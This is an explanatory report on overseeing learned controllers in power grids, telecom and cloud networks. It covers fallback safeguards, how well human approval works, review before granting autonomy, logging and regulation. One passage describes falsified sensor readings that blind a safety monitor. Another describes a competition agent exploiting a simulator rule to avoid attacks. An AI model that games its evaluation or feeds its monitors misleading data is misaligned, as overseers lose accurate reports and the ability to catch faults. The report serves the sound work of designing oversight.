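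All these tests ran on a single server, with faults that the designers had chosen and written checks for. The tests do not show how SOL would handle an unforeseen fault, or how often such faults occur in Azure. SOL added little code to the core-lending controller, which had 1,990 lines, compared with 1,900 in an earlier version without the full set of safeguards.

SOL switches to a default, but an operator can also reduce a controller's authority in steps. *Assured autonomy* (2025) proposes narrowing the permitted actions after a clear breach of a limit, returning to a conservative policy if breaches persist, and requiring human approval if the risk stays high. The thresholds for these steps have to balance missed faults against false alarms, which create work for reviewers.

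### Revoking a decision when its assumptions change

The protections so far mostly ask whether an action is acceptable now. In Amazon's 2025 outage, a check had passed but was out of date by the time the software acted on it. In September 2026 Belter and Głąbowski proposed storing each decision d as three parts: the action a, the assumptions α that make it acceptable, and the resources and other controllers δ on which it depends. At time t,

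Valid(d, t) = State(t) ⊨ α ∧ Dependencies(t) ≈ δ

This means that the current state must satisfy the assumptions, and the dependencies must not have changed beyond acceptable limits. Their example concerns a carrier, a block of radio spectrum that a cell can switch off to save energy:

1. Traffic is low, and an energy controller proposes switching off carrier X. The decision assumes that demand will stay below a threshold, the remaining capacity is enough and no other controller needs the carrier.
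2. The assurance layer, which sits between the controllers and the network, finds that all three assumptions hold.
3. A second controller predicts a rise in traffic and requests more capacity.
4. The layer checks the first decision again before carrying it out. The decision is no longer valid, although the energy controller made no mistake with the information it had.
5. Capacity has priority over saving energy, so the layer changes the action from switching off the carrier to reducing its power.

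If no such change were possible, the layer could delay or reject the action. If the carrier were already off, the layer could switch it back on.

A neural network has no explicit list of assumptions, so the layer has to assemble one from operators' rules, a record of conditions at the time of the decision, partial explanations of the model and the model's past behaviour. Where this information is incomplete, the layer may treat a decision as valid only while the recorded conditions stay the same. If traffic changes every minute, the layer could then revoke nearly every decision.

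The checks must also finish within the control loop's time limit. If a loop allows 100 milliseconds, and the decision takes 60 and its execution 25, the layer has 15 milliseconds left for its checks. Comparing every pair among 20 controllers would take 190 comparisons, so Belter and Głąbowski suggest checking only pairs that share a dependency. If time runs out, the layer rejects the lower-priority action.

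This initial architecture has not been tested, and nobody has measured how long the checks take, how complete the assumptions would be or how many useful actions the layer would block. The last check and the action would also have to happen as a single, indivisible step, or the race condition that caused Amazon's outage could recur between them.

### Where the protections fail

A limit can be wrong from the start or become wrong later. A minimum of five copies protects a service that needs four, but no longer protects it once it grows to need eight. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a shield that is recomputed as the software learns more about its environment, with pessimistic assumptions where data are scarce. This could correct an outdated limit, but the shield then depends on a learned model, and errors in the model can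 carry over to the shield.

Fallback rules can also become outdated. Suppose a software update doubles the time a new copy takes to start, from two minutes to four. The fallback now needs four spare copies when it takes over, but the old switching threshold may leave it with two. Nobody would notice while the learned controller worked well. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and that its guarantee holds only if the safety controller and decision module run correctly in every cycle. The tests of SOL and Ericsson's shield used up-to-date fallbacks, so they don't show how outdated ones would perform. Running the fallback rule on a small random share of machines would exercise it every day.

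A working fallback does not by itself provide a guarantee. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) distinguishes methods with a proven bound from practical safeguards that only monitor costs or run a baseline. It recommends reporting how often the fallback acts, along with performance, violations and overhead. A controller that spends half its time in fallback may be safe, but it provides little of the benefit it was installed to deliver.

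Rollback works only for actions that an operator can undo. Switching a carrier back on restores capacity but not the calls that dropped while it was off. Moving a service back to its old server may interrupt customers a second time. Belter and Głąbowski therefore suggest classifying actions by reversibility before taking them, and preparing a compensating action where direct reversal is impossible. If an action has no adequate remedy, safeguards must be in place before the controller takes it.

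Finally, a monitor may rely on the same faulty telemetry as the controller. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, warns that a shared sensing failure can invalidate both the permission to act and the fallback. Suppose two of four sensors report an overload and two do not. If any two could be false, no monitor can determine which pair is right. Al-Eryani proves more generally for Simplex that, to tolerate q falsified measurements without needless switching, a monitor must be able to determine whether the network is safe even when any 2q measurements are removed.

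Al-Eryani simulated six cells with six measurements derived from phones and two computed inside the base stations. The system could tolerate one false measurement. An attacker who falsified two could make one monitor's estimate of the load problem shrink while the real value passed the safety limit of 1 and reached 52.9, so the monitor never triggered. A more cautious monitor switched to fallback whenever any state consistent with the readings was too close to the limit. This kept the network safe but let the attacker force it into fallback at will.

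In this model, adding a third internal measurement let the monitor work out the true state even if all six phone-derived measurements were false. The result assumes that readings are noise-free and that an attacker cannot alter the internal measurements, but an operator can calculate before deployment whether a network has enough of them.

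## Can people supervise a controller that is usually right?

People can supervise a controller that is usually right only if they have time to check its decisions and enough practice to recognise a bad one, and automation tends to take away both. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave people the rest, which is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. By then something out of the ordinary has usually gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than normal but has had little recent practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

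### Over-reliance, lost awareness and lost skill

Three separate problems can make a supervisor ineffective. The first is over-reliance, which means accepting an action that the supervisor could recognise as wrong. For example, an engineer might approve removing copies of a web service at 8:55 despite knowing that traffic rises at nine. The second is loss of situation awareness, which means no longer knowing what state the network is in. The engineer might not know that another data centre has just failed. The third is loss of skill, which means no longer being able to do the job by hand. The engineer might know about both the traffic and the failure but have forgotten how to move the load.

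*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes an experiment that measures over-reliance. Operators judge simulated attacks on drones, see an AI detector's advice through a chat or a dashboard, and judge again. The most informative cases are those where the operator was right at first and the AI was wrong. An operator who abandons the right answer in eight of 20 such cases has an over-reliance rate of 40%. Counting how often people agree with the AI would not reveal over-reliance, because agreeing with an accurate detector is usually correct.

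Operators need time to become aware of what a system is doing. According to Bainbridge, operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who must take over at once has no such preparation. The controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. If a software error gradually slows a program down, an autoscaler can keep response times normal by adding copies until no machines are left. Bainbridge therefore recommended that automatic systems monitor for unusual trends and fail in obvious ways.

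Better alerts can improve awareness. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) reports an experiment in which people monitored autonomous ground and air vehicles for rare hazards. Tactile signals, with or without visual ones, improved their awareness compared with visual signals alone and did not add to their workload. However, the experiment measured awareness with a rating questionnaire, and people who miss a hazard may not realise it.

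Bainbridge's evidence that operators lose skill is indirect. She cites studies of process operators who had to move a plant to a new setting. Experienced operators did so smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced ones made the output swing around the target. She argues that an experienced operator who only monitors will eventually perform like an inexperienced one. The studies compared different people, so they show how skill affects performance but not how fast it fades. She proposes a short period of manual control in every shift, or regular practice in a simulator. She also warns that the first supervisors of an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it manually, which their successors will lack.

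### Why approval becomes a formality

Suppose 20 web services each have a learned autoscaler, and one engineer must approve every change the autoscalers propose. Each autoscaler makes a decision once a minute and proposes a change one time in ten, so the engineer receives 120 proposals an hour. The table shows how many the engineer can check.

| Time per check | Checks per hour | Share of proposals checked |
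|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 120 | 100% |
| 2 minutes | 30 | 25% |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 5% |

If a proper check takes two minutes, the company needs four engineers who do nothing else. One engineer can either glance at every proposal or check a quarter of them and approve the rest without reading them.

Suppose also that one proposal in 1,000 is wrong. In an eight-hour shift the engineer receives 960 proposals, of which about one is wrong. An engineer who approved every proposal without looking would be right 99.9% of the time. If the engineer checks a quarter of the proposals and catches 90% of the wrong ones among them, they stop only 22.5% of all wrong actions. The engineer will also reject some good proposals. If this happens in 1% of checks, the engineer blocks about eleven good actions for every bad one.

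Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making them keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Pressing an approval button can become just as automatic. A deeper difficulty, she points out, is that a person cannot verify the controller's decisions in real time, because companies install it to weigh more factors, faster, than a person can. The person can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable.

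People could instead supervise the controller's goals and settings. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues describe this approach for highly automated railway rescheduling in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*. Software detects delays and changes the trains' routes, speeds or platforms, while supervisors review its overall performance and adjust priorities and delay thresholds.

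### Agents that pay to raise an alarm

RTE, the French grid operator, has explored another approach, in which an agent runs a simulated grid and alerts a person when it predicts that it will fail. Marot (2022), RTE's lead AI scientist, argued in *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations* that agents from earlier competitions were too far from perfect for operators to trust them to work alone.

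An agent that constantly called for help would be useless. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2021 competition that addressed this by giving each agent an attention budget, a number representing how much of the operator's attention is available. The budget holds at most three units and refills at 1.5 units a day. Each alarm uses one unit, which takes 16 hours to replace, and the agent cannot raise an alarm when it has less than one unit left.

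An alarm counts only if it comes 10 to 60 minutes before a blackout. The ideal is 35 minutes, which should give an operator time to study the problem. The published formula for a useful alarm is

score = 100 × (1 − |35 − m| ÷ 25) × F

where m is the number of minutes between the alarm and the blackout. F is 1 if the agent names the right one of three areas and 0.67 if it does not. An agent that avoids a blackout scores 100, and one that fails without a useful alarm scores −200. The alarm score makes up 30% of the total and operating cost the other 70%. The scores that Marot and colleagues report fit a slightly different formula, in which the fraction is squared, so small errors in timing cost less.

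About 100 people took part. The table compares the two best agents over 24 simulated weeks.

| Measure | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks completed without a blackout | 16 | 16 |
| Blackouts with a useful alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with less than one unit of budget | 1.5% | 10% |

The winner looked up to four steps ahead and raised an alarm only if it found no sequence of actions that would relieve an overload. The runner-up reacted more readily to overloads and used up its alarm budget sooner. Even the winner raised roughly 80 alarms for eight blackouts, and three of those blackouts came without a useful warning. Judging by the reported scores, only one of the two agents' nine useful alarms named the right area. Some of the good timing was luck, because the agents happened to run out of budget shortly before a blackout and could not send a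 later alarm.

Marot and colleagues then tested how hard it is to predict failure. They added a simple alarm rule to two agents, one that did nothing and one that used simulations to choose corrective actions. Both agents eventually failed in all 24 scenarios. The rule gave a successful alarm in 14 scenarios for the passive agent but only 10 for the active one. A better rule, which also simulated the loss of further lines, raised these numbers to 21 and 13. An overload nearly always leads to failure if nobody acts, but a capable agent can often fix it, so that agent's failures are harder to predict. The same problem could affect any controller that is usually right.

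No people took part as operators in this competition. The budget is an assumption about human attention, and nobody tested whether an operator with 35 minutes' warning could have saved the grid.

In the 2023 competition, agents had to warn when they might not cope with losing a line in the next hour. Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) reports that the company's winning agent scored 61.13 for these warnings and the runner-up scored 48.97. This difference decided the contest, since the runner-up did slightly better on operating cost and used more of the available renewable energy.

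The 2026 challenge, by contrast, scored only operating cost and the use of renewable energy. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that had no learned decision rule and completed 189 of 208 simulated scenarios. One of the controller's policies kept selected lines disconnected, because the simulator cancels an attack on a region if one of the lines it could attack there is already out of service. A real storm could still damage other lines in that region. The score also does not measure whether the controller could warn an operator in time.

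### AI4REALNET and the evidence from operators

The 2026 challenge takes its name from AI4REALNET, a European project on power grids, railways and air traffic. According to Bessa, the project has a budget of about €4 million and runs from October 2023 to March 2027. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, an entry in the EU's research database, lists its three levels:

1. **Full human control.** People make the decisions.
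2. **Co-learning.** People and AI make decisions together and learn from each other.
3. **Full AI-based control.** The AI makes and carries out the decisions.

The third level may still be supervised. CORDIS describes the project's autonomous systems as relying on human supervision and built-in safety rules.

AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* sets out 62 indicators, 12 scenarios and two planned validation campaigns. Some indicators measure technical performance, such as how well a system recovers after simulated failures and cyberattacks. Others measure people's workload, trust and experience of using the system. The official report on the year to September 2025 describes these methods but gives no results from operators.

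The project has also funded a study of GridOptions, the tool that recommends switching actions to operators at TenneT. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested it with all eight of its users, all senior operators. The operators worked through 11 small tasks in the control room and scored an average of 90 out of 100. Four needed no help, and nobody failed a task. Their trust in AI tools averaged 69.2.

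Three of the operators then did larger tasks and rated the tool at 91.7 for usability and zero for workload. The researchers had picked two of the three because they had done especially well earlier, and the zero workload rating suggests that the tasks put them under little pressure. GridOptions shows several options with evidence for and against each, which its designers expect to reduce over-reliance. But a more important limitation of the study is that the tool never gave a poor suggestion during the test, so the study could not show whether operators would catch one.

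In a later study at TenneT, *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked operators to think aloud in two control-room sessions. As a problem gets closer, forecasts become more certain but operators have less time to decide. The researchers therefore propose that operators and AI explore several scenarios the day before, prepare a set of plans during the day, and adopt one quickly when needed. This lets operators exercise much of their judgement while they still have time. The study produced designs for this way of working but did not test whether it improves decisions.

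### When removing approval is safer

Waiting for approval can be more dangerous than acting without it. Mussi and colleagues define the last time to decide as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect in 15 minutes and a switching action takes five. The operator has ten minutes to decide, so a 35-minute study would finish too late. Bainbridge, despite her doubts about automation, argued that failures developing within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

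People also make mistakes when they check a machine. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. The study does not show that the computer would do better by itself. Engineers' judgement can be wrong even without time pressure. Microsoft's Narya experiments, for example, contradicted its engineers' expectations about repairs.

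Whether approval helps depends on the harm each kind of mistake does. Leaving aside the engineer's time, the delay to good actions and any legal duty of oversight, approval is worthwhile if

p × c × H > (1 − p) × f × D

Here p is the share of proposals that are wrong, c is the share of wrong proposals that the engineer catches, and f is the share of good proposals that the engineer rejects. H is the harm from a wrong action, and D is the harm from blocking a good one. With the earlier figures for a proper check (p = 0.1%, c = 90% and f = 1%), H must be at least about eleven times D. A switching error that could black out a city easily meets that condition, but a wrong scaling decision that the controller corrects a minute later may not.

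The values of c and f are the main evidence missing from this debate. Researchers could measure them in a simulator by randomly assigning operators to approve each action, to watch and intervene, or to leave the controller alone with its automatic checks. They would compare the total harm, including harm from delays. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) used part of this design, comparing how operators handled grid problems with and without a recommender. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to assess the AI agents themselves with people involved.

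Such a test would have to include bad proposals, but only about as often as they occur in practice, because frequent errors would make operators more alert. At 30 checks an hour and one error in 1,000, an operator would meet a bad proposal about every 33 hours. Collecting 50 would take nearly 1,700 hours, or about two working weeks for each of 20 operators. Measuring loss of skill would take longer, because the same operators would have to run the network by hand before and after months of mostly watching the controller.

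## What should be reviewed before a controller is given more authority?

Before a controller gets more authority, a review should establish what it may do, what baseline it must outperform, what conditions engineers have tested it in, how they can take back control, and who is responsible for its actions. Once people stop approving each action, this review may be the last time anyone examines the controller closely before it makes thousands of decisions.

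### Five questions for a review

Suppose a learned autoscaler proposes changes to the number of copies of a web service, and an engineer approves each one. The team that built it now wants it to remove copies without approval. A reviewer could ask five questions, and might get these answers:

1. Which actions, and in which part of the network? The controller may remove at most one copy a minute, in one data centre out of twenty. Moving the service to other machines would need a separate request.
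2. What must it beat? It must beat the Kubernetes autoscaler, tuned for this service. The team writes down the measure and the required margin before the test.
3. Under which conditions does it work? Tests covered up to twice the usual peak load and measurements up to a minute late. Outside that range, the controller has no authority.
4. What is the way back? The Kubernetes autoscaler can take over within a minute, and engineers practised the switch this month.
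5. Who answers for it? A named manager runs the service and can switch the controller off without asking the team that built it.

The answers constrain one another. For example, if the fallback needs four spare copies when it takes over, the reviewer cannot let the controller run with fewer.

The answer to the second question can end the review early. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency published with eight other agencies, advises operators, before choosing AI, to consider whether an established tool would meet their needs. It also gives a fictional example of targets set in advance, in which a system that predicts generator failures has to give 30 days' warning and cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%.

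### What each step calls for

The table is a synthesis of the test results, operating practices and official guidance on learned controllers, not a published standard.

| New authority | Evidence | Who signs | What triggers a return to the previous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend actions, after shadow running | Proposals on live data stay within limits and look at least as good as the baseline's | The engineer who runs the service | Proposals break limits, or staff often reject them for good reason |
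| Carry out each action after approval | Tests in a digital twin, including late and missing data; a working rollback; enough staff to check proposals | The operations manager | An action differs from the approved one, or a rollback fails |
| Act within limits while staff watch | A live trial against a tuned baseline; a search for conditions that cause failure; a practised fallback | The service's owner and a reviewer from outside the development team | The controller breaches a limit, does worse than the baseline or meets untested conditions |
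| Act without routine watching | A long live record for this version; tests of rare events; alarms that do not depend on the controller's own measurements | A senior executive, plus an outside assessor if failure could endanger people | An alarm or fallback fails, a serious incident occurs, or the network changes in an untested way |

An engineer on duty should be able to reduce a controller's authority immediately, but restoring it should require a new review. CISA also recommends setting thresholds for returning to systems without AI, such as minimum levels of performance or safety.

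Returning to human approval is not always safe. T-Mobile's network made about 30,000 antenna adjustments during one storm, far more than engineers could have approved. In such a case, reviewers should name a baseline controller that can take over, because the network would have no control while proposals sat unanswered.

### Change approval and staged release

Operators of large networks already have someone other than the author review a proposed change and the plan for reversing it, then release the change to a small part of the network before the rest. CISA advises operators to pass an AI system's recommendations through this process. For new AI systems, it recommends testing on dedicated equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then in production.

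A controller that acts by itself does not fit this process well. Google's cooling system acts 288 times a day, so reviewers have to approve a range of actions in advance instead of approving each one. CISA urges caution with such systems because a problem can grow before operators notice it.

Retraining also disrupts staged release. Suppose a new version runs for a week in 1% of the network, then a week in 10% and a week in 50%, before it runs everywhere. If the operator retrains the controller weekly, each version will be out of date by the time it leaves the first 1%. The operator can retrain less often, or finish releasing one version before starting on the next. Either choice means running an older version for longer, which could matter if traffic changes quickly.

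### Fresh review after retraining

Retraining can make a controller worse even when the code and the goal stay the same. Rawat warns that reinforcement learning is sensitive to its starting values and can settle on a poor policy without any sign of a problem. Each retrained version therefore needs its own tests. These should include tests in ordinary conditions, because the congestion controller Sage got worse in those conditions after retraining.

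Repeating the whole review every week would take a lot of work, so an operator might only compare each version with the one before. Small changes can pass this check every week and still add up. If each new version may choose differently from its predecessor in up to 2% of test cases, then after 25 weeks the controller could differ from the reviewed version in half of them. Also comparing each version with the last fully reviewed one would catch this.

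### What counts as a change when the policy updates itself?

Some controllers keep changing as they run, so they have no separate versions to review. Microsoft's Narya can shift towards the repairs that have worked best as new results arrive. SAIR, the autoscaler built on a language model, never changes its model's weights, but its behaviour changes whenever it stores a new example. A rule that requires review only when the weights change would never apply to SAIR. The NGMN Alliance warns that a certified agent may no longer pass the same certification after learning, and it lists self-learning as a question the industry has not settled.

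One solution is to approve how a controller learns, along with limits on how its behavior can change. For Narya, a reviewer could approve the set of repairs it may choose from, the minimum probability of trying each one, and the maximum number of servers it can withdraw at once. Learning within those limits would count as normal operation, while adding a new repair would count as a change. Similarly, under the 2024 text of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment for changes that its provider planned and documented at the first one.

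Reviewers can approve the limits on a controller, rather than each policy it learns, only if those limits rule out serious harm by themselves, because nobody will have tested every policy that could develop within them. This approach suits Narya, which chooses from a short list of repairs, better than a neural network that sets 22 cooling controls together.

A review can also go out of date while the policy stays the same, for example when a software update makes new copies slower to start. The operator should therefore record the network conditions the review relied on and treat a change in them as a change to the controller.

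### Decision logs and incident reviews

A decision log lets engineers reconstruct what a controller did. For each decision, it should record the measurements as the controller received them, the action, the version of the policy and the limits in force. If the policy chooses partly at random, the log should also include the probability of each action, which engineers need to estimate how another policy would have done. It should also include proposed actions that a shield blocked, since these may be the first sign of trouble.

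CISA recommends giving the AI its own identity in the log, distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. If an engineer and the controller share an account, an investigator may be unable to tell which of them made a change.

Twenty autoscalers that each decide once a minute produce 28,800 log entries a day, so people can read only a sample. Even a complete log records what happened but not why a neural network chose one action over another. Some tools try to explain these choices, but CISA considers it an open question whether they are good enough for industrial control.

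After an outage, many technology companies hold a blameless review. They look for the conditions that allowed the mistake instead of someone to punish, so that staff report problems openly. With a learned controller, reviewers may stop too soon, at the conclusion that "the model made a bad choice". They can instead ask why the tests missed that choice, why the controller's limits allowed it and why nobody noticed sooner. They can also run the baseline controller on the logged measurements to see whether it would have made the same mistake.

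After an incident at one site, operators should check every other site that runs the same policy. AWS applied this principle after its October 2025 outage by switching off the faulty address automation worldwide. CISA also advises operators to cover AI failures in their incident plans and to include steps for bypassing or replacing the AI system.

### What mobile operators ask for

In its August 2026 paper, the NGMN Alliance sets out what operators would need before they trust AI agents with highly autonomous networks:

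- **Agent identity.** Each agent has a provable identity and a narrow role. It receives access only for the task at hand, and the access then expires.
- **Validation in a digital twin.** The agent's proposed changes are simulated before they reach the live network.
- **Auditable execution.** Logs and traces let engineers examine an action and the reason for it afterwards.
- **Human controls.** Engineers can override the agent or stop it with a kill switch, which must shut it down in an orderly way and save its logs.

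The NGMN Alliance also wants agents to start in a supervised mode and earn more authority through a score based on their record. A single score could hide frequent failures at one kind of action. For example, an agent that makes 9,900 simple scaling decisions correctly but gets 20 out of 100 restarts wrong has an overall success rate of 99.8%. Operators would need a separate score for each kind of action.

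The NGMN Alliance wants an agent's identity to remain the same throughout its life, so that its history stays attached to that identity. But if the agent has learned during that time, part of the history describes a different policy from the one it now runs, so the log needs to record the policy's version number alongside the agent's identity.

The NGMN Alliance holds operators accountable for every action their agents start. That accountability is hard to accept if a supplier can retrain an agent remotely without telling the operator. CISA's advice on contracts would help, because under it suppliers would disclose AI features, report signs that the AI may act wrongly, and let the operator switch features off.

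TM Forum is working on the same problem. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, reports that TM Forum wants trust in AI agents to rest on proof. Pearce asks how much autonomy is safe if operators cannot prove what an agent did, why it did it and whether it stayed within its limits. A secure log can provide good evidence of what the agent did and whether it stayed within its limits, but the reason for an action is much harder to prove. According to the NGMN Alliance, a TM Forum project also covers how to introduce agents, test them in isolation and handle gradual changes in their behaviour. The project could fill a gap in TM Forum's evaluation tool, which does not measure how often the software is right.

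### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law, and its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. In the 2024 text, these include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The preamble gives examples such as systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

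Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, guarding against relying on them too much, overriding them and stopping them. It does not generally require a person to approve each action, so a controller that acts while staff watch could comply. Effective oversight would be harder to show if nobody routinely watched the controller.

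These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament, they start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for safety components in products under EU safety laws. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, attributes the higher-than-expected compliance burden partly to delays in technical standards and in member states' arrangements for assessment.

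The same law narrows the meaning of "safety component". Under its preamble, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended only for performance optimisation or automation do not qualify. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* adds a condition from the political agreement, that a failure of the optimising function must not create health or safety risks.

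A controller that decides how many copies of a web service to run will therefore usually fall outside the high-risk duties. The classification of a grid-switching agent is less clear. Its supplier may describe it as a way to reduce costs, but a wrong action could overload a line and cut power to a hospital. The European Commission's guidelines on such classifications were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* dates the narrower definition to August 2028, eight months after the duties for critical infrastructure begin.

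### Rules for grids and industrial equipment

In North America, the reliability organisation NERC writes binding standards for the high-voltage grid, subject to approval by regulators. In March 2026, the US energy regulator approved 11 revised cybersecurity standards and severity levels for violations (Federal Register, 2026). The revisions allow grid companies to use virtual machines and do not deal specifically with AI. HSI's *AI in the Control Room*, a vendor's article, points out that the standards were not written for systems that learn or update often. Utilities still have to work out who approves a model and how to track its updates.

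NERC's cybersecurity rules can apply even to a controller that only optimises performance, because they classify a computer system largely by whether its failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes, whatever its purpose. NERC has also discussed AI in control rooms in a non-binding white paper. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, presents machine learning as support for operators' decisions, which raises fewer regulatory questions than automatic control.

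CISA's voluntary guidance is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure that use operational technology, meaning computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. Operational technology includes building management systems, so the guidance would cover a controller that only saves energy on data-centre cooling, but not an autoscaler that only starts and stops software. It advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and says that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

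| Source | Binding? | Whom it covers | Does it reach a controller that only optimises performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, from December 2027 for critical infrastructure | Providers and users of high-risk systems in the EU | Usually not, if its failure would endanger nobody |
| NERC standards | Yes | Companies that own, operate or use the high-voltage grid | Yes, if it could quickly harm the grid |
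| CISA guidance | No | Critical infrastructure operators | Yes, if it acts on physical equipment |
| NGMN Alliance paper | No | Mobile operators and their suppliers | Yes, if it is an AI agent |

Telecom networks have the weakest binding rules on this subject. CircleID's *Governing the Invisible* describes a ten-country study by Avinash Agarwal and colleagues, which found that most legal frameworks were not equipped for the new risks AI brings to these networks. India's 2023 telecommunications law, for example, requires incident reports but has no specific mechanism for AI failures.

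### Too slow or too weak?

Reviewing a controller before giving it more authority can replace far more work than it creates. In the earlier example of 20 autoscalers, checking every proposal properly took four engineers at all times, or 672 hours of work a week. Even a 200-hour review after every weekly retraining would take less than a third of that. This weakens the objection that review holds back useful automation, although the NGMN Alliance notes that human oversight of major decisions already adds delay when operators handle faults.

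If a controller would save $10,000 a week, a six-week review gives up $60,000 in savings. That is hard to justify for a small change that engineers can reverse in a minute. For such changes, automatic tests and a limited release should be enough.

The opposite objection is that operators and suppliers mostly assess themselves. They benefit from a good result, and they choose the baseline, the test conditions and often which results to publish. Binding law does not always solve this. For critical infrastructure, the AI Act's 2024 text lets providers assess their own compliance without an outside body, and the Act's new definition of a safety function depends on the purpose the provider declares.

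The second objection is stronger where a mistake could endanger people or is hard to undo, as with some grid switching. An outside assessor should see the raw logs and choose some of the tests in those cases. A separate team in the same company could review cooling and scaling controllers at lower cost, provided it can refuse the request for more authority. The NGMN Alliance also suggests that operators develop test scenarios and acceptance criteria together. Shared tests would particularly help smaller operators, which cannot afford large trials.
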